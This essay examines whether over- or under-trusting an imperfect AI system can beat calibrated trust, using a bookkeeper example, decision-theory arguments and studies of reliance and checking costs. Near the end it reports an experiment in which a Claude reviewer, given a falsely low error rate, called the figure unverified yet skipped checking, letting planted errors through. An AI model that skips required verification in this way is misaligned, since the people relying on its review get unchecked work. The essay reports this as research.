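# Can Miscalibrated Trust in an Imperfect AI System Be Useful?

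## What calibrated trust in an AI system means

Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a person believes an AI system to be and how reliable it really is. Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI assistant to sort receipts into tax categories, and the assistant picks the right category 90% of the time. If she believes it is right about 90% of the time, her trust is calibrated. If she believes 99%, she over-trusts it, and if she believes 70%, she under-trusts it. Researchers who study how people work with machines mostly treat calibration as the goal, and over-trust and under-trust as faults for designers and trainers to correct. The question is whether the bookkeeper could ever do better with miscalibrated trust than with calibrated trust.

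The answer depends largely on what "trust" means, and usage varies widely. In *Between map and maze*, Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 publications on trust in healthcare AI. Twelve treated trust as a belief or confidence in the system, nineteen as an attitude, and thirty mostly as a property of the system itself, based on whether it meets principles such as transparency. An experiment that finds a benefit from trust in one of these senses may provide no evidence about the others.

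### Trust, reliance and checking

For the bookkeeper's question, trust is a person's belief about how likely the system is to be right on a given kind of task. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, treat it as the user's estimate of the probability that the system will do a task successfully. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use the word more broadly, for an attitude, based on beliefs, that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. The narrower sense leaves out some of the feeling that people associate with trust, but an estimate of a probability can be wrong by a definite amount, and miscalibration is hard to define without that.

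Reliance is what the person does with the system's output. They can accept it, check it, or do the task without it. Checking means spending effort to find out whether a particular output is right before using it.

How much people rely on a system often doesn't match how much they trust it. Suppose that checking a receipt takes the bookkeeper five minutes, and that correcting a wrong category at the end of the month takes ten. The assistant errs on one receipt in ten, so accepting its answers unchecked takes her one minute per receipt on average, against at least five for checking. She can know that about ten of today's hundred answers are wrong and still be sensible to accept all of them. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that setting it up takes more effort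 than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it.

Over-reliance is accepting output the person should have checked or rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting output she should have used. A false belief can cause either one, but so can other things. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists three causes. Operators may not notice that they can choose between the automatic and the manual option, they may misjudge how well one of the options would serve them ("appraisal errors"), or they may knowingly pick the option with the worse expected outcome ("action errors"). Only an appraisal error involves a mistaken estimate, and that may be an estimate of the operator herself rather than of the system.

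Beliefs are hard to measure, so researchers often infer them from behaviour. Okamura and Yamada had 116 people inspect simulated drone images of roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and inspecting the images themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad, and the researchers designed the images so that people would on average succeed more than 75% of the time. Participants counted as over-trusting if they chose the automatic inspection when they were better at the task, and as under-trusting if they inspected the images themselves when the drone was better.

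This rule is practical, but strictly it identifies bad reliance rather than miscalibrated trust. It counts a participant who thinks the drone is 99% accurate in good weather as calibrated, because choosing the drone is also right at its actual accuracy of 90%. Another participant might know the drone's accuracy exactly but wrongly believe that her own judgment is right 95% of the time. The rule counts her as under-trusting the drone, although she is wrong only about her own accuracy.

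### Where the ideal came from

The idea of calibrated trust predates today's AI assistants and comes from research on autopilots, process plants and other automation. Lee and See credit it to Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994). In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced much of the vocabulary still in use. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to failures of monitoring. They called neglect of automation "disuse" and blamed it largely on false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people still working in it.

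Lee and See then drew the graph that most later writers have in mind, which plots a person's trust in automation against what the automation can do. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal line where the two match, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. The definition stayed almost the same when researchers applied it to AI. In a survey of attempts to calibrate trust, Wischnewski et al. (2023) describe calibrated trust as perceived trustworthiness that matches actual trustworthiness.

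Serious cases of both too much and too little trust motivated the ideal of calibrated trust. Lee and See recall pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

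Accidents and rejected tools like these show that some miscalibration has serious downsides, so it makes sense that the field settled on matching trust to capability. But these examples can't show whether every mismatch has a downside. Lee and See carefully say that overtrust "may lead to misuse", and that inappropriate reliance depends "in part" on the match between trust and capability.

Over-trust in a particular system also differs from a trusting temperament, so evidence that trusting people perform well would not show that over-trust is useful. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure people's general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more trusting people detected 53.4% of its failures and the less trusting people only 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and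 tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

### Right on average and right case by case

A person can know an AI system's average accuracy exactly and still judge its individual answers poorly. Suppose that 80 of the bookkeeper's 100 receipts are printed and 20 are handwritten. The assistant sorts 78 of the printed ones correctly but only 12 of the handwritten ones, for a total of 90. On her own, she would sort 80% of each kind correctly. Assume for now that she either accepts the assistant's category for each receipt without checking it or sorts the receipt herself, and that only the number sorted correctly matters, not the time it takes.

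| What she believes about the assistant | What she does | Receipts sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 70% right on every receipt | Sorts everything herself | 80 |
| 90% right on every receipt | Accepts everything | 90 |
| 99% right on every receipt | Accepts everything | 90 |
| 97.5% right on printed receipts, 60% on handwritten ones | Accepts the printed ones, sorts the handwritten ones | 94 |
| Exactly which answers are wrong | Accepts the 90 right answers, sorts the other 10 | 98 |

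The user who believes 90% throughout and the user who distinguishes print from handwriting are both calibrated on average. The four extra receipts come from discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones. Lee and See use two related terms. "Resolution" is how much trust varies with capability, and "specificity" is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The moment matters with the drone in the pothole experiment. Over a flight with equal amounts of good and bad weather, the drone would be right 70% of the time, but a person who believed 70% throughout would be correct only on average and have the wrong estimate at every checkpoint.

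Writers on AI often treat the two abilities as one. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, report one definition of appropriate trust as the alignment of perceived with actual performance, and another as a user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. A user can meet the first definition by judging the system's average performance correctly, but the second requires discrimination. Peters and Visser propose, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that users need "healthy distrust" alongside trust, meaning critical reflection and attention to reasons not to rely on an answer. This is not an argument for under-trust. The bookkeeper who double-checks handwritten receipts has a more accurate picture of the assistant than the one who doesn't, and she doesn't have to believe it is worse than it is.

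The system's stated confidence, meaning the probability it reports of being right, is easily confused with the user's trust. Suppose the assistant attaches "95% sure" to answers that turn out right 80% of the time. Its stated confidence is badly calibrated, but a bookkeeper who has learned to read "95%" as "about 80%" still has calibrated trust. Conversely, accurate information on the screen does not guarantee that the user forms an accurate belief, or at least one she acts on. Okamura and Yamada displayed the automatic inspection's current reliability throughout, yet over-relying participants who got no additional warning did not change their behaviour. However, they also cite work by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated information about a system's confidence did improve calibration.

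### What would count as doing better

Miscalibrated trust is adaptive if it gives the person better results than calibrated trust would. Applying this definition requires specifying who the results are better for, over what period, and compared with what.

Piehl and colleagues rightly object that eleven of the publications in their review refer to overtrust or undertrust, which implies a right amount of trust, without addressing who decides what that amount is. In a hospital, some people judge a system by legal liability or compliance, and others by whether it is useful in the situation at hand. A vendor might gain from customers who overtrust its product, and an employer might gain from a bookkeeper who hurries through receipts and takes the blame for the mistakes. But whether overtrust is adaptive for the bookkeeper has to be judged by her results against her own goals, not by what the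 vendor or employer gains.

The period over which trust is judged matters because today's reliance affects what a person knows and can do later. Lee and See note that an operator who does not trust a system is unlikely to use it, and so may learn little about what it can do. An extra week with the assistant might look like a mistake on Friday but prove worthwhile by the end of the year. A claim that some pattern of trust is useful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the period.

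Arguments about over-reliance most often go wrong in choosing what to compare a user's behavior with. Raees and Papangelis report that research on AI advice commonly expects people to follow correct advice and disregard incorrect advice. They add that a user who accepts every answer from a highly accurate system may perform well but is merely complying, not relying appropriately. This standard compares users with someone all-knowing, so everyone appears to trust badly. By this standard, the bookkeeper who accepts all 100 answers over-relied ten times. Yet if she cannot tell the wrong answers from the right ones, accepting everything is the best she can do, and she cannot achieve the 98 receipts in the bottom row of the table.

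*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* offers a more reasonable benchmark, the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker who faces the same task as the people in the experiment. The framework then splits a person's shortfall into a loss from relying too much or too little and a loss from failing to tell the signals apart. A claim about calibration alone needs a still narrower comparison, between a miscalibrated user and a calibrated one with the same skills, information and ability to tell the signals apart. The score to beat is 90 if the bookkeeper cannot use the difference between print and handwriting, and 94 if she can.

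### Three different claims

People who say miscalibrated trust can be useful, or at least acceptable, may mean one of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

They may mean that miscalibration does no harm. A bookkeeper who believes the assistant is 99% accurate sorts as many receipts correctly as one who believes it is 90% accurate, because both beliefs are above her own 80% accuracy and lead her to accept its answers. This is clearly true in many cases, but only for the current decision. If she improves to 95% accuracy by hand, a calibrated user will stop accepting the assistant's answers and get 95 out of 100 receipts right, while an over-trusting user will keep accepting them and get 90 right.

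They may mean that perfect calibration is not worth the time it takes. To estimate the assistant's reliability, the bookkeeper has to check some of its answers. A hundred checks at five minutes each take more than eight hours, and her estimate would still typically be off by about three percentage points by chance. Reducing the typical error to one point would take 900 checks, or 75 hours. It would be odd to call her irrational for settling for a rough estimate. But the benefit here comes from the hours she saves rather than from the error she tolerates.

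Or they may mean that a false belief is more useful than a true one, so that the bookkeeper does better believing 99% or 70% than believing the true figure of 90%, even if learning it had taken no effort or expense.

One way to tell the claims apart is to ask whether she should accept the true figure if someone offered it to her with no effort on her part. If her error is harmless, accepting makes no difference to the decision in hand. If the true figure was merely too hard to get, she should accept it. She should refuse only if a false belief would serve her better than a true one, and calibration is the wrong ideal for her only in that case. That claim is much harder to defend. According to a standard argument from decision theory, it cannot be true of someone who acts sensibly on what she believes, although at least one study claims that miscalibration is sometimes necessary when trust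 itself changes the result.

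## Why accurate trust should give the best results

The argument that nothing beats calibrated trust comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice when outcomes are uncertain. It needs five premises:

- Trust affects results only through choices. What a person believes about the AI system matters because it leads her to accept, check or ignore an output, and for no other reason.
- She picks the best option given what she believes.
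- Information is free. Getting a true belief takes no more time or money than getting a false one.
- Nothing later depends on the choice. Today's decision doesn't change what she will know or be able to do tomorrow.
- There is a fact about whether the output is right.

If all five hold, no false belief can beat a true one in expectation, meaning on average over many decisions of the same kind. The proof is short. Let p be the true probability that the output is right, and b the probability that the person believes. Each option a has an expected payoff U(a, p). The person doesn't know p, so she picks the option that would be best if b were the true figure. Call that option a(b). On average it pays her U(a(b), p). Someone with a true belief picks a(p), and by definition no option pays more than a(p) when the true probability is p. So, whatever b is,

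U(a(b), p) ≤ U(a(p), p).

A true belief leads to the best available option, so a false belief can only lead to the same option or a worse one.

The inequality depends on every premise. If trust had effects of its own, b would affect the payoff directly as well as through a(b). If people didn't choose the option that seemed best given their beliefs, a person who believed p might not choose a(p). If a true belief took more effort to form than a false one, the right-hand side would shrink by the value of that extra effort. If the choice had later consequences, U would leave them out. If there were no fact about whether the output is right, p would be undefined.

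Statisticians know the same result as a property of proper scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the true probability. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, show how to turn any decision problem into such a rule by asking the person for her belief, taking the action that would be best if it were true, and giving her the resulting payoff. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains that every decision problem produces a proper scoring rule and that every proper scoring rule matches the payoff from some decision problem. The result therefore holds for any set of options and any stakes, including cases where a wrong answer loses far more than a right one gains.

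Accurate trust gives the best results in expectation, but not in every case. A person who wrongly distrusts the AI and works alone will sometimes beat a calibrated colleague when the AI is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) illustrates why such wins prove little, using two identical loan applications on which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Nobody could have had grounds for accepting the recommendation in one case and rejecting it in the other, so it makes more sense to judge a person's strategy by its expected results than by the outcome of a single case.

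The argument also doesn't show that a calibrated person beats every miscalibrated one. According to *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), acting on calibrated predictions as if they were correct is the best policy among those that use only the predictions. But a calibrated belief can still miss useful differences between cases. The bookkeeper who believed the assistant was 90% accurate on every receipt got 90 out of 100 right. Suppose a colleague believes it is right on 85% of printed receipts and 30% of handwritten ones, when the true figures are 97.5% and 60%. Her overall average of 74% is also too low. Yet she accepts the assistant's answers on printed receipts, sorts the handwritten ones herself and gets 94 right. She does better because of her better discrimination between the two kinds of receipt. Her errors don't help her, since she would also get 94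 with accurate figures.

### An AI that is right 80% of the time

Suppose the bookkeeper also has to decide which expenses are tax-deductible. The AI is right 80% of the time, she is right 70% of the time on her own, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. For each expense she either accepts the AI's answer or decides herself, and she wants to get as many right as possible.

If she believes the AI is right more than 70% of the time, she accepts all its answers and gets 80 out of 100 right, so over-trust is harmless here, as it was with the receipts, but gains her nothing. If she believes it is right less than 70% of the time, whether 10%, 60% or 69%, she decides everything herself and gets 70 right, ten fewer.

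*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives the general rule that a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever her own chance of being right is no higher than the AI's. The rule changes if an evaluator can see how much she relies on the AI and penalizes her for it. Suppose the bookkeeper minds her employer's disapproval of AI use as much as she would mind fifteen more errors in a hundred. Accepting all of the AI's answers is then worth only as much to her as 65 correct answers in a hundred, and she does better to decide for herself. Judged by accuracy alone, she relies on the AI too little, but she doesn't under-trust it, because she can make this choice knowing that it is right 80% of the time. A false belief about the AI's accuracy would not improve her position.

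Over-trust is harmless in the basic example only because the bookkeeper compares the AI with a single fixed figure, so many beliefs lead to the same choice. Suppose instead that her own accuracy is spread evenly from 50% on the hardest expenses to 100% on the easiest, that she knows how accurate she is on each, and that the AI is right 80% of the time throughout. She now accepts the AI's answer whenever b, her belief about its accuracy, is higher than her own accuracy. Her average loss, compared with someone who knows the AI's true accuracy p, is (b − p)². If she believes the AI is 99% accurate, she loses 3.6 points, because she accepts its answer even on expenses where she would have been right 90% of the time. If she believes it is 60% accurate, she loses four points, and she loses nothing only if her belief is exactly right. Forecasters already grade probabilities by this squared gap,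 which they call the Brier or quadratic score.

### Accepting 80% of the answers

The AI is right 80% of the time, but the bookkeeper does best by accepting all of its answers, because she can't tell which ones are wrong. If she accepted only 80 out of 100 to match the AI's accuracy, she would have to pick them at random. Of those 80, 64 would be right, and she would get 14 of the other 20 right herself, for a total of 78. Accepting all 100 gives her 80. In general, if she accepts a share r of the answers at random, she gets 70 + 10r right, which is highest when r is 1.

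*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) works through a harsher version. The aid is right 70% of the time, and the user working alone is right 60% of the time. But considering advice and then rejecting it takes time, so the user is right on only 40% of those problems. A user who accepts half the advice is therefore right 55% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the aid.

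Psychologists call the general pattern probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* describes the standard case, in which one button pays off on 70% of trials and another on 30%. A person who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while one who presses it on 70% of trials wins only 58%. As *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* notes, always choosing the better option earns the most when the odds are fixed and the trials are independent. If the odds can change, there may be a reason to explore by trying the worse option now and then, but this doesn't justify probability matching.

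Following an AI's recommendations as often as they are right doesn't guarantee reasonable accuracy either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its recommendations. They get every decision right if they correct all the wrong recommendations, but only a third right if they override only right ones.

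The matching standard can make over-trust look useful. By that standard, a bookkeeper who accepts all 100 answers over-relies by 20 percentage points, yet she does better than one who accepts 80. But she doesn't need excessive trust to accept them all, because anyone who knew the AI's true accuracy would do the same.

Some models use terms that are easy to misread in a similar way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a "liberal bias" towards accepting its advice becomes an advantage, and it can help even people who are poor at telling the two apart. "Bias" here means a tendency to accept advice, not a false belief about the AI, and a person can have it because she knows that the AI is more accurate than she is.

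Researchers still grade people by whether they accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Their "appropriate reliance" by this standard rose from 61.8% to 66.9% across the groups as the researchers added more detailed advice and explanations. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI, but not in how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. A participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, higher than any group's average.

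### Regret and over-reliance

If accepting a wrong answer doesn't show that someone trusted badly, researchers need another measure. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) uses regret, which is the expected payoff of the best option minus that of the option the person took. The paper simulates people, or "agents", who solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one ½ and a wrong one 0. The benchmark is an "oracle" that knows how likely each outcome is, but not which one will occur.

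Proposition 1 in the paper applies the optimality argument to this model. An agent whose beliefs match the true probabilities, and who always picks the best option, has zero expected regret. The agent will still accept some wrong answers. Suppose the AI's answers are correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, and that accepting them unchecked is the best option. Biswas weights over-reliance by severity, counting half a point for accepting a partly correct answer and a full point for accepting a wrong one. The agent's expected over-reliance is then 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15, although its expected regret is zero. The agent could reduce its over-reliance only by choosing another option, which would not give a better expected result.

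Over-reliance can fall while results get worse. If the bookkeeper believes the AI is right only 60% of the time, she accepts none of its answers, so her over-reliance is zero, but her regret is ten points. Over-reliance and regret also peaked under different conditions in Biswas's simulations, where the agents had to learn how good the AI was. Regret was highest, at 0.441, when agents used a good AI on hard tasks, although over-reliance was only 0.119. Over-reliance was highest, at 0.280, when they used a poor AI on hard tasks, but regret was much lower, at 0.167, because the agents would also have done badly on their own.

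In Biswas's model, "information is free" has to apply only to the accurate belief about how often the AI is right. Verifying an individual answer takes effort, and Proposition 1 holds anyway because the agent takes that effort into account when it chooses. The model still assumes that nothing later depends on the choice, because regret is calculated separately for each decision and doesn't include the value of what the agent learns from it.

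*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies similar reasoning to experiments with real people. It defines a person's reliance level as how often she sides with the AI when its answer differs from hers, since she has no choice to make when they agree. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. In the tax example, such a decision-maker always sides with the AI, so a bookkeeper who accepts everything doesn't over-rely. Her over-reliance would be 0.20 on Biswas's severity-weighted measure, but under both approaches she loses nothing by accepting everything.

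The researchers separate the loss from a bad reliance level from the loss from poor discrimination. They calculate the score of a rational decision-maker who must side with the AI exactly as often as a given participant did but can choose on which questions. The gap between this score and the best possible score is due to the bad reliance level, and the rest of the participant's shortfall is due to poor discrimination.

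The researchers reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants relied on the AI more than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their payoff very little. Most of their loss came from poor discrimination. The main analysis may exaggerate that loss because it fits the best possible score to the same data. However, the researchers report that a more cautious estimate supported their conclusions. This is decent evidence that too much reliance can be nearly harmless, but it can't be evidence that too much reliance helps, because the framework defines the appropriate level as the one with the highest expected payoff.

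They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, a case closer to the tax example. The AI was consistently better than the participants, who would have done better in every condition examined by always following it.

Real people don't always pick the best option given what they believe. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that most studies of alarm systems find people doing the task by hand more than they should, often with worse results than the system alone would have achieved. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people who matched faces with automated help came closest to the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. But poor results don't show whether someone had a false belief or acted badly on a true one. Hullman and colleagues examined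 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions and found that only ten gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best choice. Most of these studies therefore can't show that participants chose badly or that their trust was the cause.

### When there is no settled right answer

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that the premise that sounds safest of the five, that there is a fact about whether the output is right, fails for many of the decisions people now bring to AI. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in heavy fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Benk and Sokol ask what we could learn from the hiker's trust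 in the tool about whether this was a good decision.

Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems from "large-world" ones. In a small world, the possible situations and their consequences are known, and the probabilities are known or knowable. In a large world, people may not know what could happen, what their options are or even what they want. They note that Savage, whose work underlies modern expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds. In their view, calibration assumes three things that are often untrue in large worlds. The first is that someone can judge whether the output is correct. The second is that the standard for judging it stays the same, although an AI may change its user's goals and preferences along the way. The third is that the goals and options are fixed in advance, although working them out is often the hardest part of the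 decision.

They direct this criticism at the decision theorists, arguing that the framework for measuring reliance works only because the decision problem is already settled. They welcome the finding by Hullman and colleagues that experiments often leave the problem underspecified, but object that the proposed remedy would rule out the most interesting settings.

Hullman and colleagues had already answered part of this. They accept that researchers may want to study how people form their goals, but they think such studies should describe people's decisions without calling them good or bad. They also think that anyone who rejects expected utility as the standard should defend another with equal rigour. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) offers a more constructive reply. It treats a small-world model as a workable approximation to a larger one that the decision-maker would prefer but can't compute,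 and she can revise the small-world model as she goes. This would let decision theory apply to some large-world problems, although, according to the paper, very little formal theory exists on how to build and revise such models.

Benk and Sokol are right that the optimality argument has a limited scope, and they accept that calibration is useful within it. But their objection doesn't provide a case in which over-trust or under-trust does better. The hiker's tool correctly identified the shorter path, and the hiker could have had perfectly calibrated trust in it on that question, but the shorter path wasn't the safer one. Believing that the tool was bad at measuring distances might have led the hiker to take the other path, but only by luck. Where there is no fact about whether an output is right, there is no true level of reliability for trust to exceed or fall short of, so the claim that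 miscalibration is useful has no clear meaning either.

The other proposed exceptions are consistent with that fact but contradict something else the argument assumes. If checking takes time, effort or money, information isn't free. If a person uses an AI to learn how reliable it is, or works without it to keep up her own skill, something later depends on her choice. If wrong trust offsets another mistake, she isn't picking the best option given her belief. If trusting can itself change the result, trust doesn't matter only through her choices. The argument still holds when some errors do more harm than others, because it allows for any payoffs. Falsely low trust can help in that case only if the person fails to take the difference in harm into account when she chooses, and then she isn't picking the best option given what she believes.

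## When checking the AI costs more than it saves

The argument for calibrated trust assumes that information takes no effort to get, but checking an AI's answers takes time. Someone who checks all of them may spend more time checking than the errors would have wasted. She does better to leave some answers unchecked and let some errors through, as over-trusting people do. Whether a little over-trust is therefore useful when checking is slow depends on how much checking an accurate belief about the AI's reliability would justify.

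*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple model for working this out. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher who had substantial help from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, but readers can confirm its main results with only a little calculus.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant now drafts short financial reports for her clients, and each draft contains a wrong figure with probability q. If she spends V minutes checking a draft that has an error, she finds it with probability

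1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, she finds 63% of errors by checking for five minutes, 86% by checking for ten and 95% by checking for fifteen, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. An error that she finds takes R minutes to repair. An error that she misses costs c minutes later, when someone has to undo the damage. The model also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that she decides in advance how long to check and doesn't stop early if she finds something.

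Her expected cost per draft, in minutes, is then

V + qc − q(c − R)(1 − e^(−V/κ)).

The first term is the time she spends checking. The second is the loss from errors if she caught none of them. The third is how much checking reduces that loss, since catching an error replaces a loss of c with a loss of R.

At the start, a minute of checking finds an error with probability of about q/κ, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q(c − R)/κ is more than one, which means that q has to be higher than

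q† = κ/(c − R).

The break-even error rate is q†. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes ten hours to undo. In minutes, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the assistant's error rate is lower, the bookkeeper should accept every draft unchecked.

If its error rate is higher, she should check for a while and then stop. After V minutes, the chance that a draft still has an error she hasn't found is q·e^(−V/κ). Another minute is worth spending only while this chance is above q†, so the best checking time is

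V* = κ ln(q/q†).

If the assistant gets 9% of drafts wrong, V* is 11.8 minutes. Checking for that long, she finds about 91% of the errors, and 0.85% of her reports go out with a wrong figure. She could cut that to about 0.02% by checking each draft for half an hour, but her expected loss per draft would rise from about 18 minutes to 31.

The share of reports that go out wrong is the same 0.85% for any error rate above the break-even rate. If the assistant improves and gets only 2% of drafts wrong, the bookkeeper should cut her checking from 11.8 minutes to 4.3, and she will let through as many errors as before. An employer who sees her checking less each year while the errors continue may think she is complacent, but her trust has been accurate throughout.

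Using drafts unchecked doesn't prove over-trust either. If the assistant gets 0.5% of drafts wrong, a calibrated bookkeeper checks nothing, and one report in 200 goes out with an error. She expects to lose an average of three minutes per draft to these errors. Spending five minutes checking every draft would roughly double the time lost. She needs evidence that the error rate is this low, which can take hundreds of checks to gather, but once she has it, she is right to leave the drafts unchecked. If she can tell riskier drafts from safer ones, she should apply the same rule to each kind separately, and may be right to check only some kinds.

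In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki made a similar argument about people who monitor automated machinery. An operator with several instruments to watch will miss some faults even if she divides her attention optimally, so a missed fault doesn't show that she was complacent. To show that, an investigator would have to establish that she looked at the instrument less often than an optimal monitor would have.

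The figures depend on the assumed detection curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithmic formula, and the share of missed errors changed somewhat with the AI's error rate. The share also varies a little if the user stops at the first error she finds, from 0.77% for an AI that errs 10% of the time to 0.60% for one that errs 30% of the time.

### What believing the wrong error rate costs

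Suppose now that the bookkeeper believes the error rate is m times lower than it is. She stops checking when she thinks the chance of a remaining error has fallen to q†, but the true chance is m times that. Compared with a calibrated user, she spends κ ln m fewer minutes checking and lets through m times as many errors. The extra errors amount to (m − 1)q† per draft, and each costs c − R minutes more than it would have if she had caught it. Since q†(c − R) equals κ, the extra errors cost κ(m − 1) minutes. Her overall loss per draft is therefore

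κ(m − 1 − ln m).

This is zero when m is one and positive for every other value, so no false belief does better than the true one. The formula also covers under-trust, where m is less than one.

The table shows what happens when the assistant gets 9% of drafts wrong and the bookkeeper's estimate of that rate is either correct or off by a factor of ten.

| Error rate she believes | Checking and repairs, minutes per draft | Later cost of missed errors, minutes per draft | Total | Reports that go out wrong |
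|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (over-trust) | 0.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 8.5% |
| 9% (calibrated) | 12.6 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 0.85% |
| 90% (under-trust) | 24.2 | 0.5 | 24.7 | 0.08% |

Tenfold over-trust saves her about 12 minutes of clock time but loses her 33.5 minutes overall. Tenfold under-trust loses her about seven minutes, because the extra checking takes more minutes than the errors it prevents would have lost her. Lijo concludes that caution is the safer mistake, but that isn't a reason to prefer it to an accurate belief.

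The formula holds only if both the miscalibrated user and the calibrated one would spend some time checking. With these figures, that requires a true error rate above 8.5% for tenfold over-trust and above 0.85% for tenfold under-trust. At a true rate of 3%, a user with tenfold over-trust doesn't check at all and loses about six minutes per draft.

When the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate, its work is good enough to use unchecked. An over-trusting user then does no better or worse than a calibrated one, because neither checks. Under-trust, however, can waste time. A bookkeeper who thinks a 0.5% error rate is 5% will check each draft for almost nine minutes and lose about six minutes overall.

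Lijo proves that, whatever the shape of the detection curve, lowering a user's estimate of the error rate never makes her check for longer or catch more errors. Over-trust can therefore make her faster but not more accurate. The proof still assumes that she correctly weighs her time against the harm from missed errors.

### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, not on people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts of a brief that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for each of three companies. Each draft had either no error or one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. Lijo told it to assume that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was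 worth doing if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts had an error.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the amount of checking broadly followed what would take the least time overall. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, where a full check and no check would take almost the same time overall, 54% of reviews covered every line, and at 10% or more all of them did. The model predicts a more gradual increase, but 96% of reviews involved either no lookups or all nine. Lijo estimates that a single lookup would have saved time compared with either extreme: less than a minute per draft at 2%, and about four minutes at 5%.

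To create over-trust, Lijo set the true error rate at 30% and told the reviewer it was 3%. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none when it had the true rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. By the time values in the instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later, a net loss of 114 minutes.

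The loss came entirely from doing fewer lookups. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The reviewer's mistake was believing that the error rate was 3%. At that rate, skipping the check would have been better than a full check and only slightly worse than a single lookup. A warning did little to help. Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

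This is good evidence that over-trust can make one AI reviewer faster and less accurate when it is given explicit costs, but weak evidence about any other reviewer. Lijo acknowledges that the reviewer may simply have been following its instructions, that planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, and that the study was too small to detect anything but large effects. People rarely know the cost of a missed error so exactly, and they often don't bear all of it.

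### Who pays for missed errors

In Lijo's model, c is the total loss from a missed error, no matter who bears it. Suppose the bookkeeper loses only a tenth of that, or 60 minutes, and her employer and the client lose the rest. Her break-even error rate is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, instead of 0.85%. If the assistant gets 9% of drafts wrong and she knows it, her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she still does best for herself by checking nothing. The total loss to everyone is then 54 minutes per draft, more than the 51.2 minutes under tenfold over-trust.

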